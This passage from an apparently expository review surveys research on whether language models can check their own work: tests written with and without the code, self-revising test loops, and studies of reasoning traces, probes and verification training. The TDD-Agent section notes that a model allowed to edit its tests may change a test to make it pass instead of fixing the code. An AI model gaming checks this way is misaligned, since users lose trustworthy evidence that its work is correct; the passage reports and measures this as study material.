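    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

Among orders in whole euros, the function is wrong only for an order of exactly 50 euros, which should have free postage. The user now asks for tests. The comparison with 50 is in the model's context, so the model sensibly tests that order. It needs an expected value, and both the code and the original misreading give 5. It writes `assert postage(50) == 5`, the computer runs it, and the test passes. The user sees that the boundary case passes and has less reason than before to check it by hand.

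Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it checks an output on which the faulty program and the reference program differ. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference program. Four possible tests of `postage` show the difference:

| Assertion | On the faulty function | On a correct function | Outcome |
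|---|---|---|---|
| `postage(60) == 0` | Passes | Passes | Fault not triggered |
| `postage(50) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Triggered, not detected |
| `postage(50) == 50` | Fails | Fails | Triggered, not detected |
| `postage(50) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Triggered and detected |

In the third row, the model confused the postage with the price of the order. The test fails on the faulty function, but it would also fail on a correct one, so the failure isn't evidence of a bug.

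### Tests written with and without the code

In a fresh context, each model wrote tests from the task description alone, from the faulty code alone, and from both. In another condition, which imitated ordinary use of a coding assistant, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the request for a program and the faulty program as the model's reply.

All five models had the highest detection rate when given only the description. The table shows how many percentage points lower the rate was in other conditions, all of which included the code. Three of these conditions each added one prompting technique: the model summarised the code before writing tests, reasoned step by step about what to test (chain of thought), or questioned and corrected its finished tests (Chain-of-Verification).

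| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain of thought | Chain-of-Verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
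| Mean | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

The means come from the figures above them. The paper's summary gives slightly smaller averages for chain of thought (13.4) and the same conversation (11.7). Every difference in the table is statistically significant.

None of the three prompting techniques closed the gap, and the postage example suggests why. A model that summarises the function will write that orders above 50 euros get free postage, and a model that reasons step by step will start from the same condition. The context then contains the misreading in English as well as in code. Built-in reasoning did not clearly help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini reasoned before they answered and still lost 10.6 and 13.6 points when they wrote tests in the same conversation, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 13.8 with its reasoning off.

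When the prompt already contained the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model. So even with the correct requirement in the prompt, the models still mostly took their expected values from the program.

A fresh context helped models write better tests only if it left out the code. With the code included, the loss was about as large (13.2 points) as in the original conversation (12.7). Khullar and colleagues found that models were less lenient towards their own patches in a new conversation, but here seeing the code made the tests worse even when nothing in the prompt presented it as the model's own.

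Konstantinou and colleagues call the description-only condition a "test-driven workflow", but it lacks the step in which a programmer sees each new test fail. The benefit came from keeping the code out of the prompt. This result fits Seemann's distrust of tests added to finished code, but it doesn't test his argument about seeing new tests fail.

### Why more tests and more coverage did not help

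The description-only suites were not larger. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,521 tests from the descriptions and 2,086 in the conversations that contained its code, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 with Chain-of-Verification, and the smaller set again detected more faults.

Coverage doesn't explain the gap either. Nearly all the suites ran more than 95% of the lines, whichever way the models wrote them. For Llama 3.3, detection was 7.9 points lower in the same conversation than with the description alone, but coverage was almost the same (96.0% and 95.7%), so a team that monitored coverage would not have noticed the problem.

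The description-only suites had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. In many cases, therefore, tests written with the code reached the faulty behaviour at least as often but failed to detect it. By the study's definitions, when a suite triggered a fault without detecting it, the test expected a wrong value, either the faulty output or some other. Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected values one by one, so they say only that the quality of the assertions is the likely explanation.

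If seeing the code helps a model choose inputs but misleads it about outputs, the two tasks could be done in separate conversations. The model would propose inputs such as `postage(50)` in a conversation that contains the code, then work out the expected values in another that contains only the shop's rule and those inputs. Konstantinou and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their results make it worth trying.

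Models often write tests with wrong expected values even when the program is right. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote tests for HumanEval's problems, which come with finished solutions. Running the tests produced 151 errors, of which 64% were failed assertions. The rest were mistakes such as bad indentation or undefined names, which the Python interpreter reports and a model can repair without knowing what the program is for.

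Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three sets of deliberately weakened descriptions. Tests written from these descriptions alone still scored 10.6 to 14.0 points higher on average than tests written from the original descriptions and the code together.

### Most of the hard faults survive

Leaving out the code requires only a new conversation and nearly doubles the number of faults found, but about 75% of these hard faults remain undetected. The model may misread the shop's rule again when it writes the tests, and some tests will miss the rare inputs on which the program is wrong.

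Even in the better condition, a pass is therefore weak evidence that a program has no hard fault. Suppose that 80% of a model's programs are correct and the rest contain hard faults. If the tests never fail a correct program, a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 80% to about 84% with a detection rate of 25%, and to about 82% with a rate of 14%. Detection rates for everyday bugs should be higher, because the researchers removed crashes and easily exposed faults.

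The study also did not measure the false-alarm rate, since every program in it was faulty. The researchers could use the reference program to check which test failures were justified, but a user doesn't have one. In the postage example, `postage(50) == 0` and `postage(50) == 50` both fail, and the user has to decide which one matches the shop's rule. Tests written from a description may well disagree with correct code more often than tests copied from that code do, which would offset part of their advantage. Measuring this would require running the same experiment on correct programs.

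### Predicting the run and performing it

Konstantinou and colleagues ran all their tests on a computer. In *ProgCo*, by Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), a model writes a checking program and then works through it in text instead of executing it. The tasks were maths problems and written instructions rather than software.

In one example from Song and colleagues, a book cost $19.50 after a 25% discount, and the model must find its original price. The model writes a function that takes a proposed price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50. It writes this function from the question alone, before reading its own answer, so that the answer doesn't influence the check. The check works backwards from the answer to the facts in the question, so it doesn't repeat the original calculation. If the check fails, the model reconsiders both the answer and the checking program.

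Because the model only simulates running the program, the program can call functions that nobody has written. For example, a program that checks a letter can call `is_structured_as_letter`, and the model decides the result from its knowledge of letters. The prompt also tells the model to correct any mistakes in the checking program as it goes. This flexibility helps with vague requirements, but the program does not determine the result as it would if a computer ran it.

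It nevertheless improved the answers of all three models that Song and colleagues tested. The last column below gives the results when the model could pass difficult calculations to a real Python interpreter. IFEval is a set of more than 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

| Model and task | First answer | Model runs the check | Model runs the check with Python's help |
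|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, IFEval | 58.2% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 83.0% | 87.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 36.2% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 77.2% | 80.0% | 81.2% |

Running the tests in Python helped more on IFEval, which measures instruction following, than on MATH. Language models are bad at counting words, which Python does perfectly, so running the tests corrects many wrong predictions on IFEval. On the 500 MATH problems that Song and colleagues used, the gains were 0.4 and 1.2 points, or two and six problems. Arithmetic was apparently not the main difficulty in those checks.

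The predicted runs bring larger gains than most prompting methods. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76.5% to 83.8% after up to three rounds, while Self-Refine left it almost unchanged. Part of the improvement came from careful revision, in which Song and colleagues had the model compare its old and new answers and then solve the problem again using what it had learned. GPT-3.5 corrected 48% of the wrong answers it flagged and spoiled 15% of the right ones. Without this step, it spoiled 35% of the right answers it flagged, and accuracy rose only to 79.1%.

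Extra attempts may account for much of the rest. A majority vote over ten separate GPT-3.5 answers reached 84.5% on the school problems, the same score as ProgCo with up to five rounds. Voting isn't possible for an instruction like "write a letter in lowercase", so the IFEval results are better evidence that the checks themselves contributed.

A more recent method, described in *DuET* (2026), combines real and predicted runs to find a test's expected output. In the first route, a model writes a program from the description, and the program is run on the test's input. The result is right whenever the program is right, but if the model writes `total > 50` again, the program will wrongly give 5 as the expected postage. In the second route, the model predicts the output by working through pseudocode (an outline of a program in loose notation). The method then takes a vote between the results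 of the two routes. The vote can correct a slip in either route, but not a misreading that both share.

### Earlier loops built on self-written tests

Researchers built systems around self-written tests well before anyone measured error propagation in this way. *CodeT* (2022) has a model write many solutions and many tests for the same task, then looks for agreement between them. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which uses CodeT as a baseline, describes the steps. The model receives the start of the function with an empty body and writes only assertions, up to 500 for a HumanEval+ problem. The system runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Groups score higher if they pass more tests and contain more solutions, and the system takes its answer from the highest-scoring group.

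The empty body keeps any particular faulty solution out of the test writer's context, which matters given Konstantinou and colleagues' results. Occasional wrong tests also do little harm when hundreds of others outnumber them, but consistent misreadings do more. If seven of ten solutions wrongly charge postage on an order of exactly 50 euros, and most of the tests that cover this case expect the charge, the seven form a large group with a high score and outrank the three correct solutions. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement rule in reverse, to discard bad tests, so it is open to the same problem.

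*Reflexion* (2023) uses self-written tests to decide when to stop. The model writes up to six tests, a computer runs them, and if any fail, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. On MBPP it lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%, and the paper traces the difference to the tests:

| Benchmark (Python) | Program wrong although all its tests passed | Program right although a test failed |
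|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP | 16% | 59% |

The percentages are shares of the programs that passed and of those that failed, respectively. On MBPP, most of the programs that failed were correct, so the loop repeatedly asked the model to fix working code. *Reflexion* treats a false failure as less serious than a false pass, because the model can notice that the test is wrong and keep its code, whereas a false pass ends the loop immediately. This is reasonable for a model that checks the test before changing its code, but each false failure also gives the model another chance to break a correct program.

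An experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust measured the effects of tests and written reflection separately. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. When it reflected and revised without running any tests, it solved 52%. With tests but no written reflection, it again solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. The drop and the gain are four problems each, so they are only suggestive. Still, the drop without tests is consistent with the losses that Huang and colleagues found when models reviewed their answers with no outside information.

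After a test fails, someone still has to work out what is wrong with the program. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared how often GPT-4 repaired faulty programs when it explained the fault itself and when an experienced human programmer explained it. Repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. The relative advantage of human explanations grew as the problems became harder.

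GPT-4's explanations were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Only two of the programmers' 80 explanations contained pseudocode or explicit Python, so they were not simply handing over the solution. GPT-4 could often write the repair once it had a correct diagnosis, but its own diagnoses were wrong too often. The models in these early experiments are three years old, so their exact rates should not be applied to current models.

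### Letting the model revise its tests

Tests that a model writes for its own code may be wrong, so *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model correct them. The study had models fill in 455 missing functions in eight real Python projects. The model reads the surrounding code, writes tests for the missing function and then writes the function. A computer runs the tests, and for up to ten rounds the model may change the tests, the function or both. It never sees the project's own tests, which the researchers use at the end to decide whether the function is right.

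They compared the full method with reduced versions of it:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only, no revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| No tests, model rereads and revises the function | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, then the function, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, model revises only the function | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
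| Tests first, model revises both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with tests they could not change than when they reread their functions without tests. If a locked test is wrong, the model must either break a correct function or stop with a failing test. Locking the test file, as in the automated loop that would answer Seemann's objection, therefore has a drawback when the model wrote the tests. But if the model can edit a test, it may change the test instead of fixing the code, because that is often the easiest way to make the test pass.

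Yu, Li and colleagues looked for failures in which the model had changed a correct function to satisfy a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to suit a wrong function. These made up only 3% to 8% of each model's failures. The tests also improved over the rounds. More of the test suites passed when run on the project's correct code, and their coverage and mutation scores rose.

Most of the remaining failures were cases of error propagation, in which the function passed the model's tests but failed the project's. Some of the model's test suites also passed on the correct code, so their expected values were right but they missed the input that would have exposed the error. Others failed on the correct code, so they contained a wrong expected value. In both cases, further rounds could not help while the function passed the model's tests, because the run showed no error to fix. DeepSeek-V3.2, which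 improved most, rarely stopped after its first passing result and kept strengthening its tests.

The full method scored between 6 and 17 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that works through a command line. The advantage was largest for GPT-5-mini, which also used about a third more input text. On 224 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, the same three models gained only 0.6 to 1.7 points when a prompt asked them to work out a few test cases before writing the code, and those tests were never run. The two sets of gains are not strictly comparable because the problems were different, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from running tests and making revisions.

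### Choosing checks with labelled examples

The expected values in TDD-Agent still come from the model. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) brings in outside information at a different point, starting with answers that a benchmark has already marked right or wrong. A model proposes small Python checks, and the system runs them on all the answers. The model then receives examples of wrong answers that the checks accepted and right answers that they rejected, and it adds, removes or rewrites checks. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set of checks whose verdicts best match the benchmark's labels. The final sets contain one to six checks.

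The answers came from GPT-4.1, and five newer models wrote the checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka score each set by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a check finds most of the answers of a given kind and mislabels few others. The checks that GPT-5.4 wrote improved as follows:

| Task | F1 before the search | F1 after the search |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 38.8 | 80.1 |
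| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 |
| ComplexFuncBench (sequences of function calls) | 30.1 | 85.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 |

The low starting scores are a reason for caution about checks that a model writes without feedback. GPT-4.1 answered 36.7% of the AIME questions correctly. If F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers, a check that rejects every answer scores 38.8 on that set, and the checks from GPT-5.4 and two other models started with exactly that score. The same calculation casts doubt on one of the reported gains. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini's checks rose from 25.7, the score for accepting every answer, to 39.5, the score for rejecting every answer, so the search may only have replaced one useless check with another.

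The large gains are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each set of checks using the same labelled answers they used to score it. In a fairer test, they applied the finished checks, unchanged, to a different model's answers to the same questions. On these answers, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4's programming checks still scored 78.7. Its function-call checks, which had reached 85.1 on GPT-4.1's answers, fell to 49.7, no better than before the search. Some of the checks had apparently detected GPT-4.1's habits rather than whether an answer was right.

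Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave GPT-4.1 the best checks as tools and encouraged it to try at least one on a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on AIME, 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. The gain was probably largest on IFBench, which tests instruction following, because the model can see what to change when a check on length or format fails.

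On the programming tasks, these checks differ from ordinary tests because they examine the text of GPT-4.1's program without running it. A computer does run the checks themselves, but the researchers forbade them to execute other code, for instance through Python's `exec` and `eval` functions. A check's verdict can be informative because somebody compared it with known results beforehand. A user can't do this for a new kind of task until someone has labelled some answers.

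## Studies of reasoning traces: whether checking steps change anything

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and much of it reads like checking. Asked whether 1900 was a leap year, a model might write "yes" and then "let me double-check: 1900 divided by 4 is 475 with no remainder, so that's correct". This is a confirmatory reflection, a checking step that restates the earlier answer without changing it. Here the answer is wrong, and the check misses the error because it repeats the same incomplete rule. A check that opened with the same words but went on to note that 1900 is a century year not divisible by 400 would have corrected it.

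Researchers have counted how often checking steps change an answer, removed the steps to see what effect that has, and examined models' internal activations for signs of error detection. They mostly used maths and logic questions, because a program can mark the answers, and open models, because researchers can read their traces and activations. They did not ask a model to write a program in any of the experiments described here.

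### Counting changed answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A separate language model read each trace line by line and marked every line that gave a possible answer. It only had to recognise the quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. Human readers checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%. A program then compared each marked answer with the answer key.

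Kang and colleagues call the text between one marked answer and the next a reflection, and they classify it by what happened to the answer:

| Answer before | Answer after | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Changes from right to wrong must also have been rare, since less than 10% of reflections changed the answer at all. Corrections outnumbered these new errors, because the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, depending on the model. The text after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens. The models also reflected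 more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they did not concentrate their checks on the questions they were likely to get wrong.

### A perfect check would mostly confirm too

These percentages do not show that the checks were empty. If most answers are already right, even a perfect check will leave most of them alone. Suppose a model checks 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

| Type of check | Right answers confirmed | Wrong answers confirmed | Wrong answers corrected | Confirmatory share |
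|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Corrects half the errors | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| Confirms everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A confirmatory share "over 90%" fits every row except the first, and it would fit that one too if slightly more of the answers were right. The informative figure is how often reflection corrects a wrong answer. If 20 of every 100 reflections followed a wrong answer and two of those corrected it, the correction rate would be 10%, not 2%.

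In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on other models' traces, a wrong answer was followed by a right one in only 3.6% to 5.9% of cases. The rate stayed in that range whether none or all of the training problems came with a trace containing a successful correction. This is much better evidence of weak checking than the 90% figure. However, the models' final answers were right on only about 26% and 44% of the problems, and the rate counts only successful corrections, so it misses cases where a model detected its error but then gave a different wrong answer.

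Counting from the first answer also misses earlier checks. If a model corrects an arithmetic mistake before it states an answer, the correction shows up only as a more accurate first answer.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, included these earlier checks. They had GPT-5 label every step of traces from four models, separating "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, from "rechecks", where it verifies an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of all reflective steps. Across the sets of problems, about 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Like Kang and colleagues' main figure, this figure does not show how many of the confirmed results were wrong. GPT-5 also had to judge from the trace whether a recheck had uncovered a mistake, and may have missed errors that the model missed.

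### What is lost when the checks are removed

Removing the checks is a more direct test, because it shows how many right answers depended on them. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise a line containing a possible answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first such line. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. In a second version, another small model predicted from the question whether reflection was likely to help. When it predicted that reflection would help, reasoning could continue to the third possible answer. This version lost less accuracy, but the reduction in tokens was also smaller.

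The 3.8-point drop, which Kang and colleagues call modest, looks larger as a change in the number of errors. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, stopping early halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Some of the loss may come from the small detector stopping at a line that was not an answer.

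Stopping early removes everything after the first answer, including new approaches to the problem. Long and colleagues removed only the rechecks. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, their software inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model should move on. Suppressing every recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. Because the inserted sentence also implies that the result is correct, part of the loss may come from false assurance rather than from the missing check.

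In their main method, they suppressed only rechecks that seemed unlikely to help. They collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks, which GPT-5 had labelled by whether each found an error. When the model began a new recheck, the software looked up the 30 most similar earlier ones and suppressed the new one if more than 80% of them had found no error. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. The gains are too small to show that suppression improves reasoning, but the comparison suggests that the useful checks are concentrated in particular kinds of calculation.

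The abstract overstates the reduction in tokens when it reports up to 20.3% fewer with accuracy maintained. That figure comes from suppressing every recheck in Qwen3-8B's work on MATH-500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective method reduced tokens by at most 16.8%.

A third way to reduce checking is to alter the model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent each token. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations at the start of reflective steps and at the start of other steps, and took the difference. Subtracting a multiple of that difference whenever the model began a new step made it reflect less, and adding it made it reflect more. They could then compare different amounts of reflection on the same questions. Hard questions prompt more reflection, which is the main reason that, without such an intervention, traces with more reflection are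 less often right.

The three methods gave the following results. Yan and colleagues' figures are for MATH-500 alone, and the others are averages over five sets of problems.

| What was removed | Model | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first answer (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −3.8 points | 29.9% |
| The same, with more room on some questions | Qwen3-8B | −2.9 points | 24.5% |
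| Every recheck (Long and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | 11.4% |
| Rechecks of a kind that rarely found errors | Qwen3-8B | +0.5 points | 8.6% |
| Much of the reflection (Yan and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | −0.3 points | 20.9% |
| Much of the reflection | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.8 points | 31.6% |

These results show that checking steps sometimes matter, because broadly suppressing them usually reduces the number of right answers. They also show that most of the checks could be removed without changing the final answer. QwQ-32B lost very little accuracy when it reflected less, while the weaker Llama model lost almost four points, perhaps because it made more mistakes that a check could correct. Making the Llama model reflect more raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points and lengthened its reasoning by half.

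Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models gave the first word of a reflection, such as "wait", a lower probability when the reflection merely affirmed earlier work. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low, which made the outputs of five models 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with almost the same accuracy. Tsui found large gains from forcing the same word, but every solution it followed was wrong. The two findings are compatible, since a prompt to check can do little to improve work that is already right.

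### Following the probability of the answer

A checking step might have an effect that does not show in the written answer, such as making the model more confident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such effects in nine open models on seven sets of questions. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, then uses a fixed calculation to convert the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the activations at intermediate layers. Li and colleagues used it at the end of each step to find the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed to that answer if the probability was above 0.3.

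Li and colleagues then compared this internal commitment with whether the trace had already stated the correct answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Most mismatches were what they call "confabulated steps", in which the trace continues but the probability hardly moves. Of 1,704 such steps in 314 traces, none changed the committed answer, and 90.1% moved the probability by less than 0.001. They argue that genuine verification would have revised the answer in at least a few cases.

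The selection rule almost guarantees this result. A step counted as confabulated only if it moved the probability by less than 0.02, so a check that found an error and cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 would have been classed differently. The average probability across these steps was 0.85. A trace contained between five and six of them on average, which together could move the probability by about 0.11 at most, far too little to bring a typical case below the 0.3 threshold. The 90.1% figure is a little more informative, because 0.001 is a stricter limit than 0.02, but a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise.

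The correct answer also stayed above the threshold throughout all 314 traces. The models were already leaning towards the right answer, so a sound check would have left it in place. Li and colleagues did not select specifically for checking steps. One of their examples is a question about which of five runners had the highest average speed. The model gave the right name a probability of 0.97 after the first step, then calculated the speeds correctly over ten more steps. The question calls for these calculations, so "confabulated" is a misleading name for them, though Li and colleagues say they use the word only to describe timing.

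Their experiments with altered traces are better evidence. In 1,733 traces, they replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace, then had the model answer. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, but it dropped by about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step instead. The models apparently made little use of the content of the confabulated steps. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, where the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

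Li and colleagues also cut traces short and made the model answer at once. Cutting at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. But they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, which favours that cut. The advantage was 2.8 points over a cut one or two steps away. It came from tasks with simple answers, such as logical deduction, and there was no advantage on MATH-500 or graduate-level science questions. So the later text can be redundant when the model settles on its answer early, but this finding does not extend to problems that need a long calculation.

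In a smaller test, with 40 questions from each set, Li and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to verify each step. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Llama also went from 0% to 40% on the science questions, but zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that its original answers were unfinished or unreadable. The fall on PrOntoQA resembles the losses that Huang and colleagues found when models reviewed their own answers.

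### Signals of correctness inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about whether an answer is right even if the model's written check doesn't use it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided traces into chunks that each ended with an intermediate answer, and had another model mark those answers against the key. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations at the end of a chunk to estimate the probability that the chunk's answer is right.

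The probes' AUROC was about 0.7 or higher for every model and question set, where 0.5 is guessing. It was above 0.9 for the largest distilled Qwen model on AIME problems. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, so when they gave answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% were. A probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped at the first answer regardless of confidence, which reduced accuracy.

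Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models contain a notion of correctness but "fail to exploit it". The early-stopping result supports this for right answers, since the models kept working when they could have stopped. It is weaker evidence that the models recognise their errors, because wrong answers are more common on hard questions and a probe could do fairly well by detecting difficulty rather than the particular mistake. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

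The probe was also trained with an answer key, so the model was not judging correctness by itself. Its performance depended on the subject. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on school maths had an AUROC of 0.82 on school maths and 0.80 on the harder MATH problems, but only 0.56 on logic questions. To use such a probe on code, a programmer would need access to the model's activations and a collection of programs already marked right or wrong.

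Yan and colleagues found a related signal in the activations along their reflection direction, which predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.85 in one model but only 0.56 in another. Models also tended to be less certain about their next words just before a reflection than before other steps. Those are sensible places to check, but a misreading that the model holds with confidence would be less likely to prompt a check.

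Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that switching off as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, could disable the model's self-verification. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. The checks in this task were therefore more than a habit of phrasing. But CountDown states its target in the question, so the model can compare its result with a correct value, which the user of a new program often doesn't have.

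### How a model can overlook an arithmetic error

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced what happens inside a model when the work it checks contains a mistake. They gave four small models short arithmetic solutions and had them complete a sentence saying whether the solution was valid. Each faulty solution had a correct twin. In simplified form, the versions look like this:

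| Solution | Error |
|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | None |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | In the sum |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | In the final answer |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | The same in both places |

When the error appeared in only one place, the models judged both the faulty solution and its correct twin correctly in about 59% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model. To find the components responsible, the researchers used a fast approximation of a method that copies activations from the run on one twin into the run on the other. If copying one component's activations changes the verdict from "valid" to "invalid", that component helps cause the verdict. They approximated the method because testing every component directly would take too long.

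All four models relied heavily on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention heads that compare the numbers in the solution with each other. In the second and third rows of the table, 13 and 16 do not match, and the heads can detect the mismatch. In the last row the numbers match, so comparing them does not reveal that the sum is wrong. This is the arithmetic version of error propagation in tests.

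The models could often do the sum, but too late to use it in the check. Their middle layers compared the numbers before higher layers completed most of the arithmetic. Within a single token, information passes only upwards through the layers, so the result of the sum was not fully available for the comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

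These models had between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters and gave their verdict without writing out any reasoning. A reasoning model can work out 5 + 8 again in its trace and then compare the new result, 13, with the 16. Repeating the calculation should therefore be able to catch errors that a bare "yes, that's correct" would miss, although Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this.

Paired solutions, one correct and one containing an error, avoid the main weakness of counting confirmations, because the model faces the same check with and without an error. Researchers could test a long trace this way by copying it up to the start of a checking step, changing one earlier number, and letting the model continue from both versions. The check works if the model confirms the original and objects to the altered copy, even if it confirms nearly everything in ordinary use. If it confirms both, the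 check is ineffective. Researchers can also use inserted errors to test whether training has improved a model's ability to recover from mistakes.

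## Training experiments: whether checking can be taught

Most of the models described so far had no specific training in judging their own work. They wrote checks because their training text contained checks, so their failures may only reflect a lack of such training. If rewarding a model for correct verdicts teaches it to detect its own errors, then training can take a model beyond imitation.

Researchers usually teach checking through reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. To reward a correct verdict, researchers must already know whether the work was right, so training depends on external feedback that the model has to do without afterward.

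### Rewarding the verdict alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers to maths problems. They repeated these steps 1,000 times:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program labels every answer right or wrong by comparing it with an answer key.
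3. The software discards unusable answers and any problem on which all the answers were wrong. From the rest, it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
4. The model reads a problem with one of these answers and judges whether the answer is right. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The model gets no reward for solving a problem. Half of the answers are wrong, so a check with detection rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* gives the correct verdict in a share ½ + (*m* − *f*)/2 of cases. A model scores 50% if it approves every answer or flags every answer, and it scores higher only if it flags wrong answers more often than correct ones.

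Discarding problems the model never solved makes training more efficient, but those are the ones it is most likely to have misread or to lack the knowledge for. The training therefore mostly rewards the model for catching careless mistakes.

Charts of the smallest model's progress show that its verdicts on its own answers became much more accurate. Training the same model to solve problems brought no such improvement. Chen and colleagues also had all three models judge solutions by a different model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the traces of its own reasoning model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

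| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
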